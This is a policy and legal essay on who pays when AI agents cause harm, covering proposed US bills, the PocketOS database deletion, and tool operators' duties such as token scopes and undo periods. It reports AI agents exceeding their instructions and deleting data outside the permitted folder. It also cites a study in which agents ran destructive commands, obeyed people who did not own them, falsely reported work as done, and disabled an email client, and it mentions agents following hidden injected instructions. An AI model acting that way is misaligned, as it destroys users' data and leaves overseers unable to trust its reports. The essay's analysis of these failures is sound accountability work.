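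If Amazon refused an agent access on security grounds, it would have to explain the refusal to both the provider and the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem. The draft provisionally sets this period at 14 days, and Amazon could keep the agent locked out during that time. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could restore access if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported by Amazon's evidence.

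These grounds fit a malicious agent much better than an incompetent one. An agent that keeps ordering 40 packs of paper instead of one is neither fraudulent nor malicious, and a wrong order does not obviously threaten Amazon's systems or anyone's data. Amazon could charge for excessive traffic and complain to the FTC, which could remove the provider from the register for breaching its duties. Until the FTC did so, Amazon might have to keep admitting an agent that it knew made frequent mistakes.

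The revocation rule requires that Nadia have an easy way to withdraw her consent and notify Amazon promptly, but the draft only says that Amazon "may" then deny access. Suppose she revokes her consent at noon and the agent places an order at one o'clock. Amazon would have a hard time defending the sale, since the agent no longer had her authority, but the bill does not entitle her to a refund. If she had told her bank instead, Regulation E would treat the payment as unauthorised.

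#### What the agent would owe its user

The agent must protect the user's data, record its actions in real time and let her see the records. It may not favour itself to her detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person, and may pass its authority to another company's agent only with her specific consent.

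If Maria's storage company were large enough for the bill to apply, her agent would have broken several of these duties when it went outside the folder she named. She had given a clear direction, the harm was foreseeable, and no clause in the agent's terms could excuse the breach.

But the duties fall on the agent, which is software and cannot pay anybody. Its provider must take reasonable measures to make it comply, and is responsible for the agent's violations in FTC enforcement only if they form a "pattern or practice". If a provider with decent safeguards sells an agent that makes one expensive mistake, the agent has violated the act but the FTC may have nobody to pursue. I suspect the drafters chose this to protect small providers, but it also makes the duties look stronger than they are.

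The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of one of its consumer protection rules and count each affected user separately when setting a fine. The maximum is more than $50,000 per violation, so a fault that affected 1,000 users could in theory cost over $50 million. The government would keep the fines, though the FTC can also ask a court to order refunds or damages for consumers. The draft gives Nadia no right to sue, so she could only complain to the FTC and hope that it took up the case.

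#### The losses it leaves where they fall

Davis Wright Tremaine conclude that the bill does not address how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. In their example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than she expected. The bill does not settle whether the booking binds her, and existing rules on unauthorised payments only partly cover the case.

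The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office explains that the FTC would work with a group of financial regulators and other agencies to develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The provision does not settle who pays when such harm occurs, and it does not cover consumers' losses.

State law would fill some of the gap, because the bill overrides it only where the two are inconsistent. In California, breaking a law that protects a particular group can create a presumption of negligence if the violation leads to injury or property damage. That could help the guest who ate the peanut biscuits, provided the law protects guests as well as users. It would do little to help Nadia recover the $195 in return postage, which is a purely financial loss.

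### The PocketOS facts under each bill

The table assumes that each proposal had been in force on 24 April 2026.

| Proposal | Who could sue | Whom | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Rental-firm owners who trade in their own names; attorneys general | Cursor and Anthropic; PocketOS if the developer cannot pay | Careless design with a safer alternative available, a missing warning, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect |
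| AI Agent Accountability Act | PocketOS and perhaps the rental firms; attorneys general | Cursor and Anthropic; PocketOS as operator | The deletion counts as hacking; the developer left out reasonable safeguards and should have known the risk, or the operator knew it |
| CLAIM Act draft | Rental firms, if lost income counts as harm | Cursor or Anthropic, as developers | The agent caused the harm; no proof of carelessness |
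| AI AGENT Act | Nobody | Nobody | None: Railway is not a large consumer platform |

Attorneys general are unlikely to spend much time on $30,000 of lost car rentals, so the first and third rows matter most. None of the four proposals is aimed at Railway, even though an undo in its API would have prevented most of the loss. The AI LEAD Act could cover Railway only through that very broad definition of an AI system. The AI AGENT Act is the only one of the four bills with duties for tool operators, but it exempts all but the largest consumer services.

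### The argument over strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants developers of advanced AI to pay for the harm it causes, whether or not they were careless. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

In his academic work, Weil compares building advanced AI to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, for which American courts already impose strict liability. His main argument is that strict liability gives companies a reason to take precautions that courts cannot see. Suppose safer training would cost a model provider $2 million and prevent a hundred deletions that would each cause $40,000 in damage, or $4 million in all. Under negligence law, the provider pays nothing if no victim can prove that such training was feasible, so it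 saves $2 million by skipping it. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the $4 million, so it has a reason to do the training even if nobody outside the company knows about it.

He adds that no company could pay for a true catastrophe, so the threat of liability would not deter companies enough. He would therefore allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

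This argument is strong for the most dangerous systems but weaker for a coding agent, since losing a weekend's bookings is not much like the harm blasting can cause. Some supporters accept such a limit. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced AI, has published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when they cannot get the evidence held by a few laboratories, and that the laboratories use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the model. Both reasons also apply to smaller accidents, and PocketOS's contracts are a fair example of the second.

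The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing law works better than new rules. Taken literally, Bessent's statement fits the CLAIM Act better than current law, under which the rental firms would probably recover nothing from the companies that created the agent.

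The administration's position is easier to defend as a view about timing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September that centuries-old common law is flexible enough for new and complex situations. A judge can decide one case about one agent, while Congress has to write definitions for products that change every few months, and the AI LEAD Act's definition shows how that can go wrong. But Ohm did not think common law was enough, and he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

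Leake Andersson says it is unclear whether the administration would support the AI LEAD Act or think it breaches the administration's policy of keeping burdens on developers low.

#### Innovation and careless customers

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Roll Call reported that at the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised the need to stay ahead of China.

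Whether liability would slow the industry much depends largely on how often agents cause damage. Suppose Cursor charges each customer $200 a month and has to pay for every $40,000 deletion. If one customer in 10,000 has a deletion each month, Cursor needs another $4 a month from each customer, which is too little to threaten the American AI industry. If the rate is one in 100, it needs another $400, which triples the price to $600. That would reduce sales, but customers and outsiders already bear those losses, and the higher price would make them visible. The critics' argument is stronger for rare, enormous losses that no insurer will cover, because a small developer could not spread those over its customers at any price.

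In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, Durbin says companies should "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". The sponsors' one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee says the bill rewards safe design without preventing anyone from developing useful systems.

Another objection is that developers would end up paying for what their customers did. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a customer's substantial modification, and a customer who intentionally misuses the system can be liable as a developer. But the bill is lenient toward customers who are merely careless. In the example of Elena's broken leg, a jury assigned PocketOS 40% of the blame, or $80,000. Under the bill, PocketOS could leave the federal case if mislaying a token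 was the worst thing it had done and the developers were able to pay. The bill lets a deployer recover money from a developer, but it has no matching rule for a developer that has paid a careless deployer's share, so Cursor would have to look for one in state law.

I think the critics are right about this part. Deployers choose what an agent can access, and a law that excuses their ordinary carelessness gives them less reason to choose carefully. Hawley's own later bill would make users liable for reckless deployment, but that standard would still excuse most mistakes like PocketOS's.

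### What happens to the bills in January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce S. 2937, S. 5051 and the Hawley-Murphy bill under new numbers, and the committees would start over. Trahan's discussion draft has not been introduced, so it cannot lapse, and she could revise it and introduce it in the new Congress.

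Durbin did not run for re-election in 2026, so the AI LEAD Act also needs a new Democratic lead sponsor. Its ideas may return in another form. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate draft that includes similar negligence, strict liability and warranty claims and would also override state regulatory frameworks for AI.

A new law would take time to affect agents. The AI AGENT Act, for example, would apply when the FTC issued its regulations or one year after enactment, whichever came first. If Congress passed it unchanged and the president signed it in June 2027, platforms might not have to admit the first registered agents until June 2028.

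## Whether tool operators have a duty to enforce agent permissions

S. 5051 would give the largest consumer platforms some duties towards agents, but none of the four proposals is designed to make an ordinary cloud host pay for carrying out a command it should have held back. Someone like Elena would have to persuade a court that negligence law already requires the host to hold back such commands. Her chances depend on what enforcing an agent's permission involves, which could be anything from rejecting an expired token to working out what Maria meant by "out of date". The table divides the supposed duty into five levels, from easiest to hardest.

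| Duty | What the tool operator can observe | Cost | Current standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour a token's scope and revocation | The token and the requested action | Low | Mostly required, if the service uses OAuth |
| Offer narrow scopes | Its own commands, but not which ones a task needs | Design work, more complicated permission screens | Recommended |
| Delay or confirm irreversible actions | Whether it can undo a command | Storage for a delay, users' time for a confirmation | Supported, not required |
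| Identify callers as agents | The name a caller gives, and its traffic | Low if agents cooperate, high if they hide | Not required |
| Check that an action matches what the user wanted | Usually nothing about the instruction | High, including a loss of privacy | Not required |

### Honouring the token

Services that use OAuth already have to check a token before acting on it, and those that adopt Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) must return an error if the token is invalid or expired. The service should also check who owns the file or other item that a command refers to. Otherwise, an agent could use one user's valid token to reach another user's file by sending that file's number. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, tells developers to check ownership on every call.

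Revocation is less reliable. A companion standard to OAuth requires support for revoking the long-lived keys that programs use to renew their access, but only recommends it for access tokens. Suppose Maria revokes her agent's access at noon, and its current token runs until 12:50. If the storage server checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the agent can keep deleting files for another 50 minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines revocation as the immediate invalidation of an agent's credentials, and this delay doesn't meet that definition. The storage company could eliminate the delay by checking the token with the issuing server on every request, or shorten it by issuing tokens that last five minutes.

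Sub-agents make permissions harder to enforce. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a sub-agent can continue after the main agent has changed its plan, and that a queued action can remain pending after the approval behind it has ended. A storage company can block every token derived from a user's approval only if it, or the server that issued the tokens, has recorded which tokens came from that approval.

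### Offering narrow scopes

A storage company decides which permissions Maria can grant, though it cannot know which ones her task needs. Under the Model Context Protocol, a service should tell the agent's software which permissions, called scopes, a request requires, and the software should ask for only those. The agent could start with permission to read. When it first tried to delete something, the service would reject the request and specify the missing scope, which the software could then ask Maria to grant.

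These are recommendations, and the default is less cautious. If the service doesn't name the scope it needs, the agent's software should request every scope on the service's published list. That list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but if a company lists every scope, agents will arrive with very broad tokens.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) distinguish limits on resources, such as Maria's folder, from limits on tasks, such as deleting only out-of-date files. They would rely mainly on resource limits because they do not consider natural language reliable enough to enforce limits by itself. The storage company could therefore offer a token limited to one folder without understanding Maria's purpose. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, mentions an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests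 that can express such detailed permissions.

A missing permission can also lead to more damage. In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a live test environment. One agent had no tool for deleting a single email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email client to protect the secret.

Customers do not always limit what an agent can do when they have the option. According to a blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026), only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's server for agents. This suggests that an optional safeguard will leave many customers unprotected, although many of those who leave it off presumably need their agents to make changes and are not necessarily careless.

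### Delaying or confirming irreversible actions

A hosting company knows which of its commands it can undo, even though it doesn't know what the data is worth. The Model Context Protocol lets a service label a tool as read-only, and some agent software treats every unlabelled tool as risky. The programming editor VS Code, for instance, prompts the user before its Copilot agent runs any tool without that label. The service can also request confirmation itself, but the answer comes back through the agent's software.

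Zhou and Zhang describe a research design called SUDP that avoids that weakness. A separate custodian holds the credentials, ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation, and carries out only that operation. An agent with approval to delete an old draft could not use that approval to delete the scans.

Confirmations also lose their value if people see too many of them. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send so many login requests that the victim eventually approves one. A delay still works when the user isn't paying attention, because she doesn't have to do anything when the command is given. But delays suit some actions much better than others. A host can keep a deleted volume for two days, while an email that arrived two days late would often be useless.

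### Identifying agents

Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, reports that agents now make almost 20% of its monthly interactive queries. It can count these queries because they arrive through an interface built for agents. An agent that logs in with a person's password is much harder to recognise.

Even when an agent uses the dedicated interface, the calling program supplies its own name. According to the protocol's security guidance, an attacker's program on a user's computer can present a legitimate program's identity document, so both the server and the user see the legitimate name (Model Context Protocol). South and colleagues propose a stronger system, in which the agent carries an identity token and a separate delegation token that the user has signed. A service could verify both with an identity provider it trusts.

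No American standard yet requires tool operators to enforce agent permissions. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project on agents inside businesses. It deferred work on external agents from untrusted sources, which are the kind a storage company or a shop has to deal with. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), but the project page still lists the project as soliciting comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

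Identifying agents would let a storage company apply a longer undo period to them and would produce better records, though it would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong file. According to Kotz, two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct what happened and assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority.

### Checking what the user wanted

Zhou and Zhang explain why a service cannot infer the user's permission from the goal alone. There may be several ways to reach the same goal, and permission for one does not cover the others. Maria wanted a tidy folder, and the agent could have archived the old files, deleted them, or sent them to another company's sorting service, but she had approved only deleting them.

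The delegation token that South and colleagues propose could include a summary of the agent's goal and limits. But if the agent writes the summary, the service must rely on the agent's account, and an agent that has followed a stranger's hidden instructions may report the stranger's goal. If the service reads Maria's whole conversation instead, it gains access to a lot of private information to check one deletion.

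The paper proposes having an AI model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user reviews before the agent starts. Once Maria has approved the rule "delete only in Drafts" and the storage company has accepted it, the company no longer has to interpret her wishes and only has to honour the limit on the token. Better permission standards would therefore reduce part of this very difficult duty to the easiest one, honouring a token's limits.

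### Where an American duty could come from

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* distinguishes people who create a risk of physical harm from people who merely fail to prevent harm caused by someone else. The first group ordinarily owes reasonable care. Railway would place itself in the second group because PocketOS and its agent produced the dangerous command. Elena would answer that Railway designed a command that destroyed data immediately, and that its own servers carried it out.

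*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) could weaken Elena's claim. A driver using Apple's video-calling app crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. The girl's parents argued that Apple had developed a way to lock the app while a person was driving but hadn't used it. A California appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty of care, so having a safety feature available does not by itself create a duty to install it. Elena could distinguish the case because Railway's software deleted the record of the worn brakes, while Apple's software did not steer the car. But Railway is even further removed from the driving than Apple was, and a court could well reject her claim for that reason.

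Another possible basis for a duty is a *voluntary undertaking*. A company that takes on protecting someone must do it with reasonable care if its failure increases the danger or people rely on its protection. In April, Railway's undo feature covered deletions made in the dashboard but not those made through the API. Elena would have to show that PocketOS relied on Railway to protect it against API deletions too, and nothing Crane has published suggests that. The argument is stronger now that Railway has extended the undo to the API. If the undo failed in the future, a customer who had relied on it could point to a specific protection Railway had promised.

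#### What companies should have foreseen

*Agents of Chaos* appeared in February 2026, two months before the PocketOS deletion. Its eleven case studies include agents running destructive commands, obeying people who did not own them, and reporting work as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. The paper shows that such failures were publicly known before the deletion, but not how often ordinary agents fail, because the researchers had given their agents unrestricted access to the command line and were trying to break them.

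Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published incidents of irreversible, unauthorised actions mean a deployer knows or ought to know about this kind of harm. An agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the deployer. The paper is about deployers and relies mainly on Australian and British law, but its reasoning applies reasonably well to a host that advertises to users of agents. For damage that happens from now on, a claimant can also cite the PocketOS incident and NIST's warning that agents may find forgotten credentials or delete entire datasets.

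Foreseeability still isn't enough to establish a duty. Apple could also foresee that people would use their phones while driving.

#### What other companies do

Courts treat an industry's customs as evidence of reasonable care, and Railway could show that many hosts execute a valid delete command immediately. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) limits that defence. Two tugs without working radios could not receive the weather forecast and lost their coal barges in a storm. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

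The radio is a good comparison for an undo because both were cheap, already available and used by some competitors. Railway had installed an undo in its own dashboard. Industry custom is also moving towards tighter control of agents. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends enforcing an agent's scope somewhere the operator controls, instead of relying on the agent to stay within it. It cites a GitHub system that gives agents read-only access and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions. Guidance described by Enterprise Security Tech similarly recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges.

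California does not allow evidence of a defendant's repairs after an accident to prove negligence, so Elena could not use Railway's later change to its API to show that Railway had been negligent. Without this rule, companies might hesitate to fix a danger. She could still use the dashboard's undo feature as evidence, because it existed before the deletion. Someone suing a different host could probably also cite Railway's change as evidence of what hosts can do.

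#### Who could use the duty

Even if a court accepted all this, the economic loss rule would still prevent most victims other than Elena from recovering their losses. Two of the *J'Aire* factors favour the rental firms, because their losses were foreseeable and liability would encourage hosts to prevent similar ones. But Railway probably didn't know which rental firms PocketOS served, and after the gas leak decision that would probably defeat the firms' claim.

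### The Hand test for a 48-hour undo

If a duty exists, a court can use the Hand formula to help decide whether the tool operator breached it by leaving out the undo feature. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose customers of a cloud host delete one million volumes a year through its API, with an average size of 6 gigabytes. Keeping each one for 48 hours means that the host stores about 33,000 gigabytes of deleted data at any time:

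6,000,000 GB × 2 ÷ 365 ≈ 33,000 GB

At $0.10 per gigabyte per month, storage costs about $40,000 a year. Programming and support add $20,000, so the burden *B* is $60,000.

Suppose one deletion in 100,000 is a serious mistake, which makes ten a year, and each costs $40,000 on average, for an expected annual loss of $400,000. The undo would prevent only part of this loss, because some customers would notice too late and others would suffer an outage before they recovered their data. If it prevents three quarters, it saves $300,000 a year at a cost of $60,000, and leaving it out would be negligent.

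The result depends on the assumptions:

- The undo breaks even at two serious mistakes a year instead of ten.
- If the average loss is $2,000, the undo saves only $15,000 a year, and leaving it out would not be negligent.
- If a court counts only physical injuries, the savings may be small. Suppose one serious mistake in 200 leads to a $200,000 injury like Elena's. The expected loss from injuries is $10,000 a year, and the undo prevents $7,500 of that.

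The last result matters most for tool operators. Almost all the damage from deleted data is financial, so a court that ignores financial loss might find that the law did not require a very worthwhile precaution.

In this example, a confirmation step would cost more than the delay. If each of the million deletions took a person ten seconds to approve, customers would spend almost 2,800 hours a year approving them, at a cost of about $167,000 if their time is worth $60 an hour. A court comparing the two precautions should therefore consider the delay first.

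### The cheapest way to prevent the loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to place the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. When an agent permanently deletes data, the host will often be that party. If the host builds an undo feature, it protects every customer, whichever agent or model they use. Otherwise, each customer has to arrange its own protection.

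The host should not necessarily pay for everything. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 how liability rules affect the care that both sides of an accident take. If both can reduce the risk, making only one pay removes the other's reason to be careful.

For example, suppose the same host's customers could spend a total of $30,000 a year to keep their tokens away from their agents, which would halve whatever losses remained.

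| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Customers only | $30,000 | $200,000 | $230,000 |
| Host only | $60,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Both | $90,000 | $50,000 | $140,000 |

If contracts leave every loss with the customers, the host saves $60,000 by omitting the undo feature, and the total cost is $230,000. If the host must pay for every loss however careless its customers are, the customers save $30,000 by leaving their tokens unprotected, and the total cost is $160,000. A negligence rule can produce a lower total cost than either, because the host builds the undo feature to avoid liability and the customers, who bear the remaining losses, have a reason to protect their tokens.

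Agent developers should also face some liability, because their software can compare the instruction an agent receives with the command it issues, and because the host cannot undo some harms, such as a secret emailed to the wrong person. Liability should be spread across several companies because one of them may be too poor to pay damages and therefore have little reason to take care.

The case for a legal duty is strongest when the victim is not the host's customer. Customers can sometimes get safeguards without a legal duty. If an undo costs $60,000 and saves $300,000, they should be willing to pay for it, and Railway improved its API within days without a court order. But many customers only learn that a deletion is permanent after it happens, and outsiders such as Elena have no say in what the host and its customers agree to.

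### Objections to a duty

Tool operators can argue that a valid token counts as the customer's instruction. Burgess partly supports them. In his theory, nobody can make a promise on another's behalf, and a service is responsible only for serious bugs and for making its best effort to keep its own promises. On this view, Railway would have to honour the limits of its tokens and any undo it advertised, but would not have to add protections it never offered. Burgess adds that negligent policies could change how blame is divided, which makes his position more compatible with a duty than his general rule suggests.

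The law of agency also helps the service. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, an outsider may rely on the reasonable appearance that an agent has permission from the person it represents. South and colleagues explain that this saves outsiders from investigating every agent. But Elena never gave anyone a token, and the doctrine determines only whether a customer is bound by what was done in its name, not whether a host should make deletions recoverable.

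American legislators have already put some of the losses from missing safeguards on the company that runs an automated system, even when the instruction it received was valid. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with such a system can sometimes avoid the consequences if the system gave her no chance to correct the mistake. The rule concerns transactions and a person's own errors, so it probably doesn't cover a deletion by an agent.

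Services are right that they cannot see the user's purpose. That is almost enough reason not to require them to check it, but the objection doesn't apply to an undo function, which protects Maria without anyone knowing what she wanted. South and colleagues also warn that when safety depends on an outside party enforcing the rules, that party's reliability becomes a critical weakness.

#### Would customers become careless?

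A company that knows its host can restore everything may take less care with its access tokens. Shared fault rules limit this problem by reducing or eliminating a careless customer's compensation. In most cases the customer also suffers an outage, even if the host restores its data. PocketOS, for example, lost a weekend to the outage although it recovered its data.

The objection is stronger against a duty to compensate than against a duty to provide a way to undo actions. People delete files more casually when they know they can restore them from a recycle bin, but few would conclude that computers should not have one.

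#### Small companies and volunteers

The Hand formula already makes some allowance for small services. Suppose a hobbyist runs a free tool through which users delete 200 files a year, and an undo feature would cost $5,000 to build. With the same error rate and average loss as before, the feature would prevent an expected loss of $60 a year, so leaving it out is not negligent. If the tool only passes commands to a large storage company, that company is also better placed to keep the deleted files.

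Volunteers would still have reason to worry, because defending a lawsuit can cost more than adding an undo feature, even if they win. A statute could exempt people who publish free code but do not run a service with it. Whoever operates the tool and holds the data would then remain responsible.

#### Safety as an excuse to block competitors

A platform that is liable for agents' mistakes has a defensible reason to block agents, including those that compete with its own. The Model Context Protocol's guidance already allows services to do this by admitting only programs from approved domains, and it says they keep full control over their access policies. In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, security concerns were already difficult to separate from commercial ones.

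This problem is more serious for some duties than for others. A rule that every deletion must be recoverable for 48 hours applies equally to people, scripts and agents, so it gives a platform no reason to exclude anybody. A duty to judge whether an agent is trustworthy, or whether it understood its user, would give the platform both a motive and an excuse to exclude agents. S. 5051 would require platforms to justify such exclusions to a regulator.

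### Which duties the law could require

The law could require every company that issues or accepts access tokens to honour them. If Maria revoked an agent's access and the storage company still let it delete files 50 minutes later, she would have a simple argument that the company's permission system had not worked as promised.

Commercial hosts whose tokens can destroy valuable data plausibly have a duty to offer narrowly scoped ones, especially if customers have asked for them. EU security rules lend some support to this by already requiring many cloud companies to apply least privilege to their own systems. A customer who chose a broad token when a suitable narrow one was available should bear much of the resulting loss.

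The most useful duty that the law does not yet clearly impose is to provide an **undo period**, during which customers can recover deleted data. It fits companies that store other people's data and can keep a deleted copy cheaply, whether their customers are programmers or families. These companies should still be able to offer immediate deletion to customers who deliberately choose it. American negligence law covers so few financial losses that a statute would probably have to create the duty for it to help businesses like the rental firms. The duty would not suit payments, where banks have their own rules, or messages that have to arrive at once.

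Courts should be reluctant to award damages against tool operators for failing to identify agents as long as agents can easily disguise themselves and no common standard for identifying them exists. Legislators could first require developers to identify their agents, and then require large platforms to keep records of what those agents did.

An independent tool operator should not have a duty to check an agent's commands against the user's purpose unless it has accepted the user's limits in a form its software can check, as a bank does when a customer sets a payment limit. A company that runs both the agent and the storage could fairly be expected to make that check. If Maria used one company's agent to tidy files on the same company's servers, that company would have both her instruction to stay in Drafts and the command to delete the scans, so it could compare them.
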